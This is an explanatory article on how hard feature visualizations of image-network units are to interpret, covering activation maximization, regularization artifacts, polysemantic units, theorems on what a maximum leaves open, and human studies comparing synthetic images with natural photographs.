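# How hard feature visualizations are to use: effort, cognitive load and cost in interpreting neural networks

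## What feature visualization is and what it asks of the viewer

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A program builds a synthetic picture that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the picture and tries to work out what that part responds to. The technique dates from 2009, but researchers were slow to test how well people can use the pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well they help people predict a network's inner responses, and knew of no earlier study that had done so.

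An image network passes its input through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network (CNN), each layer has many small filters. A filter slides over the image, or over the output of the layer below, and produces a number at every position that is higher the better the local pattern fits the filter. The grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. A *unit* is the part of the network under study, usually one channel, and its *activation* is the size of its response. Borowski and colleagues calculate a channel's activation by averaging its grid. Units in the lower layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and units in the higher layers to objects or parts of objects.

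### From noise to a finished picture

The procedure behind feature visualization is activation maximization, a name that comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation it produces in the chosen unit. In the form now usual, the program looks for the image

x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

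where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. (Erhan and colleagues had no such penalty. They only held the overall size of the pixel values fixed, since otherwise the program could raise the activation by turning up the contrast.)

Nobody can solve this equation directly for a deep network, so the program climbs towards a solution in small steps. It starts with random noise, runs the noise through the network and reads off the activation. Then it computes, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel changed slightly, and it shifts all the pixels a little way in the direction that helps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write one step as

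x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

with ε₁ and ε₂ as the step sizes for the activation and the penalty. Training a network uses the same calculus, but there the weights change and the images stay put. Here the weights stay frozen and the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard recipe, took 2,560 steps for each picture.

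Without the penalty, the loop can produce images that a person can't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show one that strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" output, and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but in which a person sees only fine-grained noise. *Regularization* is the general name for methods that steer the image towards something a person can recognize. One approach is to penalize fine detail, either by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels (the "total variation") or by blurring the image slightly at every step. This removes noise, but it also weakens real edges.

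Another method is to transform the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, but keeps larger shapes. A third method searches only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. This gives the most photographic results, though it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

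That last worry applies to some degree to every regularizer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximizing a(x) − λR(x) implicitly assumes that R describes what natural images are like. R never does so exactly, so the finished picture reflects both what activates the unit and what the regularizer favors. A viewer who sees smooth, rounded forms can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit responds to smoothness or the penalty produced it.

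A single run also produces only one picture, though a unit may respond to several different things. Starting again from new noise doesn't help much. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They saw this as good news, because each unit seemed to have one dominant pattern that was easy to find. Nguyen and colleagues report the same convergence in their survey but consider it a defect, because larger networks contain units that respond to several kinds of image (one face-detecting unit responded to both human and lion faces), and repeated runs keep producing the same kind.

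Olah and colleagues chose the *diversity term* as their remedy. The program optimizes several pictures of the same unit together and adds a reward for making them differ. To compare two pictures, it records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer responds together for each one, then measures how similar the two records are. The reward can also introduce details, such as stray eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit.

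Most work on feature visualization between 2009 and 2017 focused on regularization. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several new regularizers because earlier pictures were hard to recognize. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, tried to show the separate facets of a unit by starting the optimization from averages of similar training images instead of from noise. Olah and colleagues then combined random transformations with a switch from pixel coordinates to spatial frequencies, which produced good pictures faster. Researchers judged progress mostly by eye. Nguyen and colleagues compared the output of seven methods side by side, picked the most natural-looking, and called this a subjective judgement.

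### What else can go on the screen

The obvious alternative to a synthetic picture is a *natural exemplar*, a real image from a dataset that activates the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through a network and drew their exemplars from those with the highest activations. Exemplars are easy to recognize but can be ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the viewer can't tell from that photograph whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. And if a unit responds to several kinds of image, the top nine photographs may all show the same kind.

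A *heatmap* marks which regions of a given image drive the response, so it helps show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts heatmaps, which explain one image at a time, with feature visualizations, which are meant to show what the unit is sensitive to in general. A text description replaces pictures with a phrase such as "bodies of water", written by a person or a language model.

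All of these fail on some units because those units have no single meaning. A *polysemantic unit* responds strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. Many researchers therefore now explain *sparse autoencoder features* instead of individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one thing. The sparse autoencoders trained in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) use 38 directions at a time, out of 7,680 for most of the networks studied. Zhou and colleagues made sets of four pictures for 100 such features and for 100 ordinary neurons, and had the language model GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each set showed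 a shared concept. It gave a passing score to 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. This was a small pilot without human raters, so it is better evidence of the pictures' consistency than of what people get from them.

Current displays often combine several of these aids. For each feature, participants in the study by Colin and colleagues saw one synthetic picture, nine natural exemplars and nine heatmaps, a total of nineteen images before the first answer.

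### One viewer at work

In Borowski and colleagues' main setup, the viewer sees two sets of nine *reference images*. Those on one side of the screen activate the unit strongly, and those on the other side activate it least. In the middle are two photographs, the *query images*, and the viewer has to choose which one also activates the unit strongly. The viewer answers by clicking a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) beside the chosen photograph, and the screen then shows the right answer. There is no time limit.

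Olah and colleagues work through an example that helps show what a viewer does between looking and clicking. The first synthetic picture of the unit shows two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so a viewer could reasonably guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further pictures, made with the diversity term, don't fit that guess. Some have no eyes, and in one the edges curve upwards. The viewer has to go back over the pictures and look for what they still have in common, which seems to be a furry texture. Real photographs mostly match what this new guess predicts, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture happen to resemble dog fur.

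The viewer here had to hold a guess in mind while comparing pictures, notice the picture that contradicted it, and find another guess. This is a lot of work for one unit, and it required both the extra pictures and the real photographs. Participants in the experiment had less chance to revise a guess this way. Apart from a few repeats, each unit appeared once with each kind of reference image, and feedback came only after the question about that unit was over, so the experiment mostly captures first guesses.

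In other tasks, Colin and colleagues had some participants click on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. This requires putting into words what the pictures share, and a viewer can recognize a texture without having a name for it.

### Usability, cognitive load and fatigue

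Whether a picture is worth this work depends on who is looking and what for. The standard definition of usability accounts for both. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, confirmed in 2023), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals, in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", including time, human effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.

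Under this definition, usability depends on how the picture is used and is not a property of the picture itself. The same feature visualization might be enough for a researcher who wants a first hunch about a unit but not for an auditor who has to predict how the unit will respond to a thousand new photographs. In an experiment, the share of correct predictions measures effectiveness, and the time people need to reach that share is one measure of efficiency. For satisfaction, Borowski and colleagues had people use a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive they found the pictures.

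These measures can give different results. Colin and colleagues compared features from six networks and found that people were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2. But DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and last on how well different people's descriptions agreed. Its lead in confidence was small, since the networks' averages ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 out of 5, but people's feeling of having understood a feature is still a poor measure of effectiveness.

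*Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. *Fatigue* is a decline in performance, or in willingness to continue, that builds up with time on a task. People often confuse the two. A few participants in Borowski and colleagues' study called the synthetic pictures exhausting to understand, and they may have meant either. Slow answers don't show which, because a person may be slow when the task is demanding, when they are tired, or when they are being careful. For this reason, some researchers in other fields use workload questionnaires.

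A hard but short task causes high cognitive load but little fatigue. Someone who is asked a single question about the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars has to keep several incompatible guesses in mind, but only for a minute or so.

A task can also be easy but long. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants worked on two sparse autoencoder units, one for leafless tree branches and one for bodies of water. After working out the concept, they scored how strongly the unit would respond in each patch of ten images, giving sixteen scores per image. Judging whether a patch contains water is not difficult, but participants made at least 160 such judgements, and the session took 25 minutes on average. The study's designers dealt with load and length separately, cutting the scoring scale from eleven levels to three to reduce cognitive load and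 limiting the study to two units because of the time.

Low cognitive load and high satisfaction are of little use if the viewer learns nothing from a feature visualization. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that the feature visualization of a unit came out as the *Mona Lisa*, while the network still classified photographs almost exactly as before. A viewer recognizes the picture effortlessly, and perhaps with some enjoyment, but learns nothing about what the unit responds to in photographs.

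### Reading cost and generation cost

All of this is *reading cost*, the human time and effort that go into understanding an explanation. *Generation cost* is the computing time that goes into producing it. On a single H100, a processor for AI work, Zhou and colleagues needed 48 seconds per picture with MACO, a 2023 version of activation maximization, and 96 seconds with EnergyDPS, their own method, which steers an image generator towards the feature. Finding natural exemplars took 4,252 seconds, or about 71 minutes, because the program scanned the whole of ImageNet. (One scan can record the responses of many units at once, so the cost per unit would be far lower for someone studying a whole layer.)

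An image that is quick to produce is not necessarily quick to interpret, or vice versa. A picture that takes under a minute to compute may take a person longer than that to understand, while photographs found through an hour's search may make sense at a glance. Faster processors shorten the time it takes to generate images but don't make them easier to interpret.

Feature visualizations also take human time before any viewer sees them. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses. Several runs aimed at a brain region that responds to faces gave pictures of varying clarity, and the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends making several pictures and choosing between them by eye. A computer can't yet make that choice by picking the highest activation, so someone has to look at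 the rejected pictures too, and that time should count as part of the effort of reading the pictures.

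## Why optimized images are hard to read

Many optimized images are hard to read because activation maximization keeps any change that raises the activation, whether or not a person can make sense of it. Other difficulties come from the unit itself, which may respond to something people have no word for, or to several things at once. Better images would not remove these difficulties.

### Patterns that photographs don't contain

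The cause of the fine-grained noise in unregularized pictures is partly known. Most image networks use smaller grids of numbers in later layers, which they produce by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. When the program works backwards to find how much each pixel matters, these steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the result, which carries over into the picture. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important but partial explanation. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that networks can make good use of fine textures and colour statistics that people may not recognize. If so, some of the noise is real information about the network that people can't read.

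Regularization removes most of these artifacts, and researchers still depend on it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 recipe because plain optimization often produces the same artifacts. But regularized images have oddities of their own, most obviously repetition. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) used several methods to visualize ImageNet classes and found that the 2017 recipe and MACO both tended to fill the image with copies of the same pattern. This happened on a standard convolutional network and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

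Maximizing a channel's average activation favors images that repeat a pattern. One dog's face in a corner raises the average a little, and twenty faces raise it much more. A viewer then has to decide whether the channel detects dogs' faces or a texture made of eyes and noses. The repetition doesn't help, because the program would have repeated either one.

Colours come out unnatural for a similar reason. A colour that is rare in photographs may still activate the unit, and then the program will use it. In one comparison by Görgün and colleagues, blue and yellow dominate a picture of a dog. The 2017 recipe partly corrects for this by measuring how colours vary together in the training images and adjusting its steps to match. This changes which images the optimization tends to produce, but it doesn't rule out strange colours.

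The picture can also contain things that have nothing to do with the unit. Photographs of birds often include grass, so channels that respond to grass are often active when a beak detector is. Görgün and colleagues argue that activation maximization does nothing to discourage such companions, and a viewer may take the grass for part of the feature. (They were introducing a rival method, so they had a reason to look for faults, but complaints about repeated and irrelevant patterns go back to the early work on feature visualization.)

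An unnatural picture isn't always hard to read, though. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows a visualization of a unit that detects dogs' heads from any angle. The geometry is impossible, but Olah and colleagues found the picture very informative, and real photographs confirmed their reading. Most people know what a dog's head looks like and can ignore how the parts fit together. They have much less knowledge to rely on when the parts themselves are unfamiliar.

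### Ten times the normal activation

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, the synthetic images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as natural exemplars did, even though exemplars are photographs with unusually high activations. So a feature visualization shows what the unit does at activation levels that no ordinary photograph reaches.

Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization early, once the activation matched that of the best photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural than the usual ones, had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. They judged the images by eye and didn't test them on participants. Still, the result suggests that this optimization method produces recognizable shapes only after the activation has gone far past its natural level.

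The size of the gap depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that, in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, synthetic and natural images produced activations in closer ranges. For some units, a few photographs produced slightly higher activations than the feature visualization.

An image that activates a unit very strongly also shows the viewer little about patterns that excite the unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. These patterns may matter more in practice because photographs contain them more often.

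### Easy units and hard ones

An appendix by Borowski and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on what makes particular units hard to interpret. For each of the 45 units in their first experiment, they counted how many participants had chosen the right query image, then looked through the pictures for an explanation. They had selected four of every five units at random and the rest because those units looked interpretable.

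On the easiest units, all ten participants answered correctly with both synthetic and natural reference images. These units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes. The reference images might show dogs on one side and humans on the other, or round things and angular ones. Colour and texture also helped on units nearly everyone got right. A unit's depth in the network made little difference, although units in the lowest and highest of the nine layers seemed slightly harder.

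On the hardest unit for synthetic images, only four participants were right, compared with nine when they saw photographs. For another unit, four were right with photographs and nine with synthetic images. In both cases, the reference images in the harder set differed a lot from one another. Borowski and colleagues also found it difficult to identify a concept in the first unit's synthetic images, so they were unsure what to compare.

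These numbers come from only ten responses per unit for each kind of reference image. Suppose every unit were equally easy and each participant had an 80% chance of being right, which is close to the average for synthetic images. There would still be about a one in four chance that at least one of the 45 units got four or fewer correct answers by luck. The contrast between four and nine is therefore suggestive at best. The explanations are also the researchers' impressions, formed afterwards. They write that they were often surprised when participants got the answer right, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

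With those reservations, their list of causes is still the best starting point, and other work has examples of most of them.

**References that differ too much.** A viewer has to find what the reference images share, and this gets harder as they become less alike. The diversity term makes them less alike on purpose. It can be useful: for one unit in *Feature Visualization*, it brought out several kinds of ball where a single picture had shown less. But the pictures didn't separate footballs cleanly from golf balls or tennis balls, so the viewer had to do some of the sorting. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the diversity term also spoiled some simple units. One unit in the lowest layer seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The stripes were surprisingly clear in the photographs, while in the synthetic images the orientation of the lines looked random. (Participants coped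 about equally well with both, with seven correct answers from synthetic images and eight from photographs.)

Some optimized images are hard to read because they show features that match no concept people already have. *Zoom In* describes a family of units called high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found these units confusing at first but simple in retrospect. People wouldn't think of such a feature in advance, so a viewer who tries familiar objects and textures won't arrive at it. Once someone has identified and named the feature, others can recognize it much faster.

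For some units, only an eye or a small round shape in earthy colours seemed to matter. Such a detail takes up little of the picture, and the viewer can't know beforehand that it matters more than everything around it.

In one question, where the right answer was a photograph of a frog, the synthetic images gave conflicting cues. The strongly activating images contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and something like limbs, all of which fit a frog. A participant could notice both resemblances without knowing which to rely on. Eight of the ten participants still answered correctly for this unit, though they didn't all see the same photographs.

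**Polysemantic units** respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes the cat unit as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In*, written a little over two years later by an overlapping group of specialists, describes the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues say that it isn't responding to something subtle that cats and cars have in common. A newcomer will probably look for a common element anyway, because that works for most other units, and could spend a long time on it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows an equally arbitrary unit, which seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". Newer kinds of network have such units too. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies networks that handle both images and text, includes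 one that responds strongly to doughnuts and carrots.

Polysemantic units also make it harder to study how units work together. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, there are effectively 25 connections to think about, but only one weight for all of them.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues asked how much a viewer could learn about a unit's response to other images from seeing exactly the image that activates it most.

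One analysis treats a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation, also scaled to between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, f_max and f_min. These images are better than what a viewer would get in practice, because real optimization only approximates them. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for a new image.

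One strategy requires no thought. The viewer always guesses the value halfway between f_min and f_max, and is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The first theorem shows that no strategy can guarantee an error below half the range. For any unit and any rule for turning the pictures into predictions, some function of the same type has exactly the same visualization but makes the rule wrong by at least that much on some image. This holds whether the viewer knows nothing about f or knows that it is a neural network, that training has minimized its average error, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it only ever rises (or only ever falls) as pixel values increase.

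A second theorem covers the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Again, success is not guaranteed unless the function is constant. This result also holds for convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points.

A small example shows why. Let x be a single number, say the strength of a striped pattern on a grey background, and take two units whose activations follow straight lines between these values:

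| Stripe strength x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both units respond most to full stripes and least to plain grey, so their visualizations are identical. But faint stripes barely activate A and activate B almost fully. If the viewer guesses 0.5 for the midpoint, they are wrong by 0.4 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues use a more extreme pair in their proof. One function stays at its minimum up to the midpoint and the other has already reached its maximum there, so they differ by the whole range. (Each then has many images that tie for the minimum or the maximum, and the visualization shows one of them.)

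The image that activates a unit most strongly shows the viewer that full stripes are enough to produce a strong response. It doesn't show whether faint stripes would also be enough, whether a quite different image would activate the unit nearly as strongly, or which parts of the image are unnecessary for that response.

It is debatable how much this matters for real networks. The theorems concern the worst case, and people in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider that result compatible with the theorems, because a viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit a particular unit, and because the query images came from the two extremes of activation, which are the easiest to tell apart. They argue that the viewer still can't tell from the picture whether those habits fit. Nobody has worked out how often training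 produces misleading pairs like A and B, but the functions in the proofs are simple enough that training could easily produce them.

The same argument applies to natural exemplars. Two functions can have the same top ten photographs and still behave differently on everything else. So the theorems explain why any set of extreme examples leaves the viewer uncertain, but not why synthetic examples should be harder to use than real ones.

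### Different routes through the network

A separate finding may help explain that. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes feature visualizations the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, the network Borowski and colleagues also studied, because each unit in that layer is meant to detect one known class, such as a breed of dog.

Researchers made ten visualizations of each of ten classes. They ran these and a set of photographs through the network, recorded the activations in every layer and calculated how similar the activation patterns were. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

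In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. A picture made to represent cats produced activations about as similar to those from cat photographs as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers would be harmless, since those layers respond to edges and textures, which a synthetic picture isn't expected to share with a photograph. Low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem because those layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should have the parts of a cat.

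Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would score badly by repeating the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only kinds of object that the network wasn't trained to classify. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind in these collections still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled ordinary photographs. So either being unusual doesn't explain the visualizations' low scores, or they are far more unusual to the network than photographs of new kinds of object.

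A detail in the picture may therefore be there because it excites the unit through a path in the network that photographs hardly activate. Studying that detail would teach the viewer about the picture but little about how the network recognizes cats. However, the test covered only last-layer units in one network with one method, and units in the middle of a network may be different. A high score also wouldn't prove that a picture is trustworthy. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows realistic cows on grass, the network will process the picture much like a photograph, but the viewer will still wrongly think that the unit detects cows.

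People with access to a network can also alter its feature visualizations on purpose while leaving its normal behaviour almost unchanged, as the *Mona Lisa* example showed.

### Assumptions and added evidence

The theorems leave two ways out. A viewer can know more about the function in advance, or can gather evidence beyond its extremes.

Suppose the viewer of the striped units knows that the activation never changes by more than 1.2 times the change in x, a limit called a Lipschitz bound. The activation at the midpoint must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes both A and B. At x = 0.7 it must be at least 0.64, so the viewer knows it is closer to the maximum than to the minimum. With a looser bound of 2, the activation at the midpoint could again be anything from 0 to 1. If the function is a straight line in one variable, two points determine it completely, but two points are generally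 not enough with two or more variables, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an image change a network's response a great deal, suggest that ordinary networks don't satisfy a usefully tight bound.

A weaker version of the idea may still hold in practice. Geirhos and colleagues expected units that behave more linearly to be easier for people to understand. For 84 units, they started activation maximization from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the optimization path turned at each step. People in an earlier experiment had tended to predict a unit better when its path turned less in the first few steps (correlation −0.36). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line was essentially uncorrelated with people's performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

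Combining feature visualizations with other evidence has worked better so far. Olah and colleagues used seven kinds of evidence to argue that certain units in Inception-V1 detect curves. Feature visualizations of these units show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The researchers also recorded how the units responded to drawn curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and rotated photographs to see whether one unit stopped responding as the next began. They then examined the weights that feed into the units and checked which later units use their output. Finally, they built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

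Tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs measure the function between its extremes, which fills the gap that the theorems identify, just as a single test with faint stripes would tell unit A from unit B. Even so, Olah and colleagues don't rule out that something else occasionally activates the curve detectors. They also say that some of these checks take a lot of effort for more abstract features, such as dog heads.

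The weights may also help with polysemantic units. *PURE* (2024) uses the connections leading into a unit to separate its different meanings, so that a viewer can look at them one at a time. This takes more computation, but it probably reduces the viewer's effort.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualizations with real images. Researchers who follow this advice spend much of their effort checking those ideas after seeing a visualization.

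How to reduce that effort depends on what causes it. The unit that responds to stripes seems to have been confusing because the synthetic pictures were poor, so better pictures or a few photographs would help. The unit that responds to cats and cars is complicated, and even a well-designed complete display of it will take longer to read than a display of a curve detector. If a viewer wants to know how strongly a half-hidden cat would activate that unit, looking longer won't help, because the picture doesn't contain the answer. The viewer may feel stuck in all three cases, and a slow or wrong answer in an experiment doesn't show which one applies. Researchers can test how much of the difficulty comes from the synthetic pictures by giving people photographs for the same units and seeing whether they do better.

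## Laboratory tests of predicting what activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues made this comparison in 2020. They included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised when the photographs did better than the synthetic images.

Before Borowski and colleagues ran their experiment, supporters of feature visualization had pointed to pictures that seemed to show exactly what a unit detects. Sceptics suspected that published pictures came from units that were unusually easy to interpret, or that regularization made the pictures look more meaningful than they were. Borowski and colleagues designed a task that had a right answer and gave participants the best possible chance of success. They took units from across the network so that the result wouldn't depend on a few easy ones.

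### What a participant did

Participants sat in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, 60 centimetres from the screen. The standard layout, described earlier, had nine strongly activating references on the right, nine weakly activating ones on the left and the two query photographs in the middle. The computer recorded how long participants took to choose a photograph, and a green box then marked the correct one.

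Suppose the images on the right are full of thin curved stripes, those on the left are mostly flat colour, and the two in the middle show a zebra and a bowl of soup. A participant can choose the zebra without knowing what a unit is. In their summary of the study, Borowski and colleagues write that the question is essentially which of the middle images is more similar to those on the right. Many of the real questions were much harder because the references had no obvious theme.

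To choose the query photographs, a program ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated the unit. In the standard layout, it took the correct query from those ranked 91st to 110th and the wrong one from the bottom 20, so fewer than one photograph in a thousand could serve as a query for any given unit.

### Ten experts and 45 units

The first experiment had ten participants, all of whom knew or had worked with convolutional networks. It tested 45 units from nine layers of Inception-V1. Each of these layers has four branches, which process the same input in different ways. Borowski and colleagues picked one unit at random from each branch, then added one unit per layer that looked interpretable.

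Every participant answered a question about every unit under three conditions: with synthetic references, with natural references and with none. Each participant therefore answered 135 main questions, plus practice questions, a few repeats and some catch trials. The query photographs for a unit changed between conditions because the feedback would otherwise have given away the answer. The sets of queries rotated among participants, which made it less likely that one condition would have easier queries by chance. With ten participants numbered in order, nine of the ten sets shown with natural references were also shown to other participants with synthetic ones.

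Without references, participants scored close to the 50% expected by chance, so any higher score had to come from the references. Participants were right 82% of the time (±4 percentage points) with synthetic references and 92% of the time (±2) with natural references, which were photographs. The margins are two standard errors of the average across participants, and each condition had 450 answers. Participants scored higher with natural references in most layers and branches.

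When participants answered correctly, they also chose the highest confidence level much more often with natural photographs as references than with feature visualizations.

People took about 3.7 seconds less to answer correctly with photographs than with synthetic images. They also made fewer mistakes with photographs, so they probably weren't faster because they took less care. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation, because Borowski and colleagues varied which kind of reference came first. Most plausibly, people need longer to work out what synthetic images have in common.

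Response time is still only an indirect sign of effort. It includes the time participants spent looking over eighteen references, forming a guess, comparing it with two photographs and moving the mouse, but doesn't show which of these steps took longer. Someone who gives up on a confusing unit and guesses may even answer quickly. The 3.7-second figure also excludes time spent on wrong answers, which were more common with synthetic references.

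A few seconds hardly matter for a single unit, but if the same difference held for every unit, someone working through a thousand would spend about an extra hour on the synthetic images and still make more mistakes.

### One image or eighteen

Researchers present feature visualizations in different ways. Some publications show one picture per unit, others show several, and a few add pictures that activate the unit as little as possible. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested four layouts:

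- one strongly activating image
- one strongly activating image and one weakly activating image
- nine strongly activating images
- nine strongly activating images and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment

They had chosen nine as the standard number because participants in pilot tests preferred it to four.

This experiment had 23 participants and used 80 units chosen at random from five layers. For each of four layouts, each participant answered 20 main questions with synthetic references and 20 with natural ones, or 160 in total. The 80 units formed four sets, and each set rotated through the layouts, so every layout used the same units.

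Participants predicted more accurately from photographs than from synthetic images in every layout. With one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time when it was a photograph and 64% of the time when it was synthetic. Adding a weakly activating image improved accuracy for both kinds of image, and so did showing nine strongly activating images instead of one. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy reached 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

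Going from one image to eighteen therefore added 8 percentage points for synthetic images and 18 for photographs. One photograph (73%) was about as useful as eighteen synthetic images (72%), which is probably the study's most important result about reading effort. The second experiment didn't measure effort directly either, but eighteen synthetic images are very likely at least as much work to take in as one photograph.

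Extra photographs may have helped so much more because a single photograph contains many things that don't matter, such as a background or a second object, and a viewer can discard these once other photographs lack them. Extra synthetic images may help less because they share the same artifacts, or because the diversity term has added details unrelated to the unit. The weakly activating images help in another way, since a participant can sometimes rule out the wrong query photograph by seeing that it resembles them. The experiment wasn't designed to test these explanations.

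The two experiments gave similar results for photographs but not for synthetic images. In the same eighteen-image layout, photographs scored 92% in the first experiment and 91% in the second, while synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. The first experiment included nine units that looked interpretable, but these can't account for the whole drop. Even if participants had answered every question about those nine correctly, they would have needed more than 77% on the other 36 to average 82%. The random draw of units and the constant changes of layout, which gave participants less time to get used to each one, may also have contributed. Photographs therefore had an advantage of 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second, and there's no strong reason to prefer either figure as an estimate for the whole network.

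### How much information one choice carries

Accuracy scores can understate the difference between the two kinds of reference, because a participant who learns nothing from them still scores 50%. Another way to compare the references is to calculate how much information a participant's choice gives about which query photograph is correct. Borowski and colleagues don't calculate this, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate.

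Before the participant chooses, either photograph could be correct with equal probability. That is one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Suppose the participant is right with probability p, and is equally likely to make a mistake whichever photograph is correct. Someone who sees only the participant's choice can then give the chosen photograph a probability of p. The uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy

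H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so the choice carries 1 − H(p) bits. At 50% accuracy this is 0, and at 100% it is 1. For synthetic references in the first experiment, H(0.82) is about 0.68, which leaves 0.32 bits. For natural references, H(0.92) is about 0.40, which leaves 0.60 bits.

| Experiment and layout | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: bits | Natural: accuracy | Natural: bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
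| First, eighteen images | 82% | 0.32 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Second, one image | 64% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.16 |
| Second, eighteen images | 72% | 0.14 | 91% | 0.56 |

By this measure, a choice made with photographs in the first experiment carried nearly twice as much information as one made with synthetic images. In the second experiment's eighteen-image layout, it carried about four times as much.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the accuracy scores are averages over units that differed a lot in difficulty. If participants were always right about 64% of the units and guessed on the rest, their average accuracy would still be 82%, but their choices would carry an average of 0.64 bits, twice the figure in the table. (This assumes that the person reading the choices knows which units are easy.) A similar mixture would raise the figure for natural references from 0.60 to 0.84. In principle,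 then, synthetic images could lead to lower accuracy than natural references but slightly more information per choice, if their units were split this way and the natural references were equally useful for every unit. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the averages alone don't rule it out.

Calculating the bits separately for each unit wouldn't solve the problem, because the first experiment has only ten answers per unit for each kind of reference. A group with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right about one time in nine, and treating that score as the group's true accuracy would give a full bit per choice.

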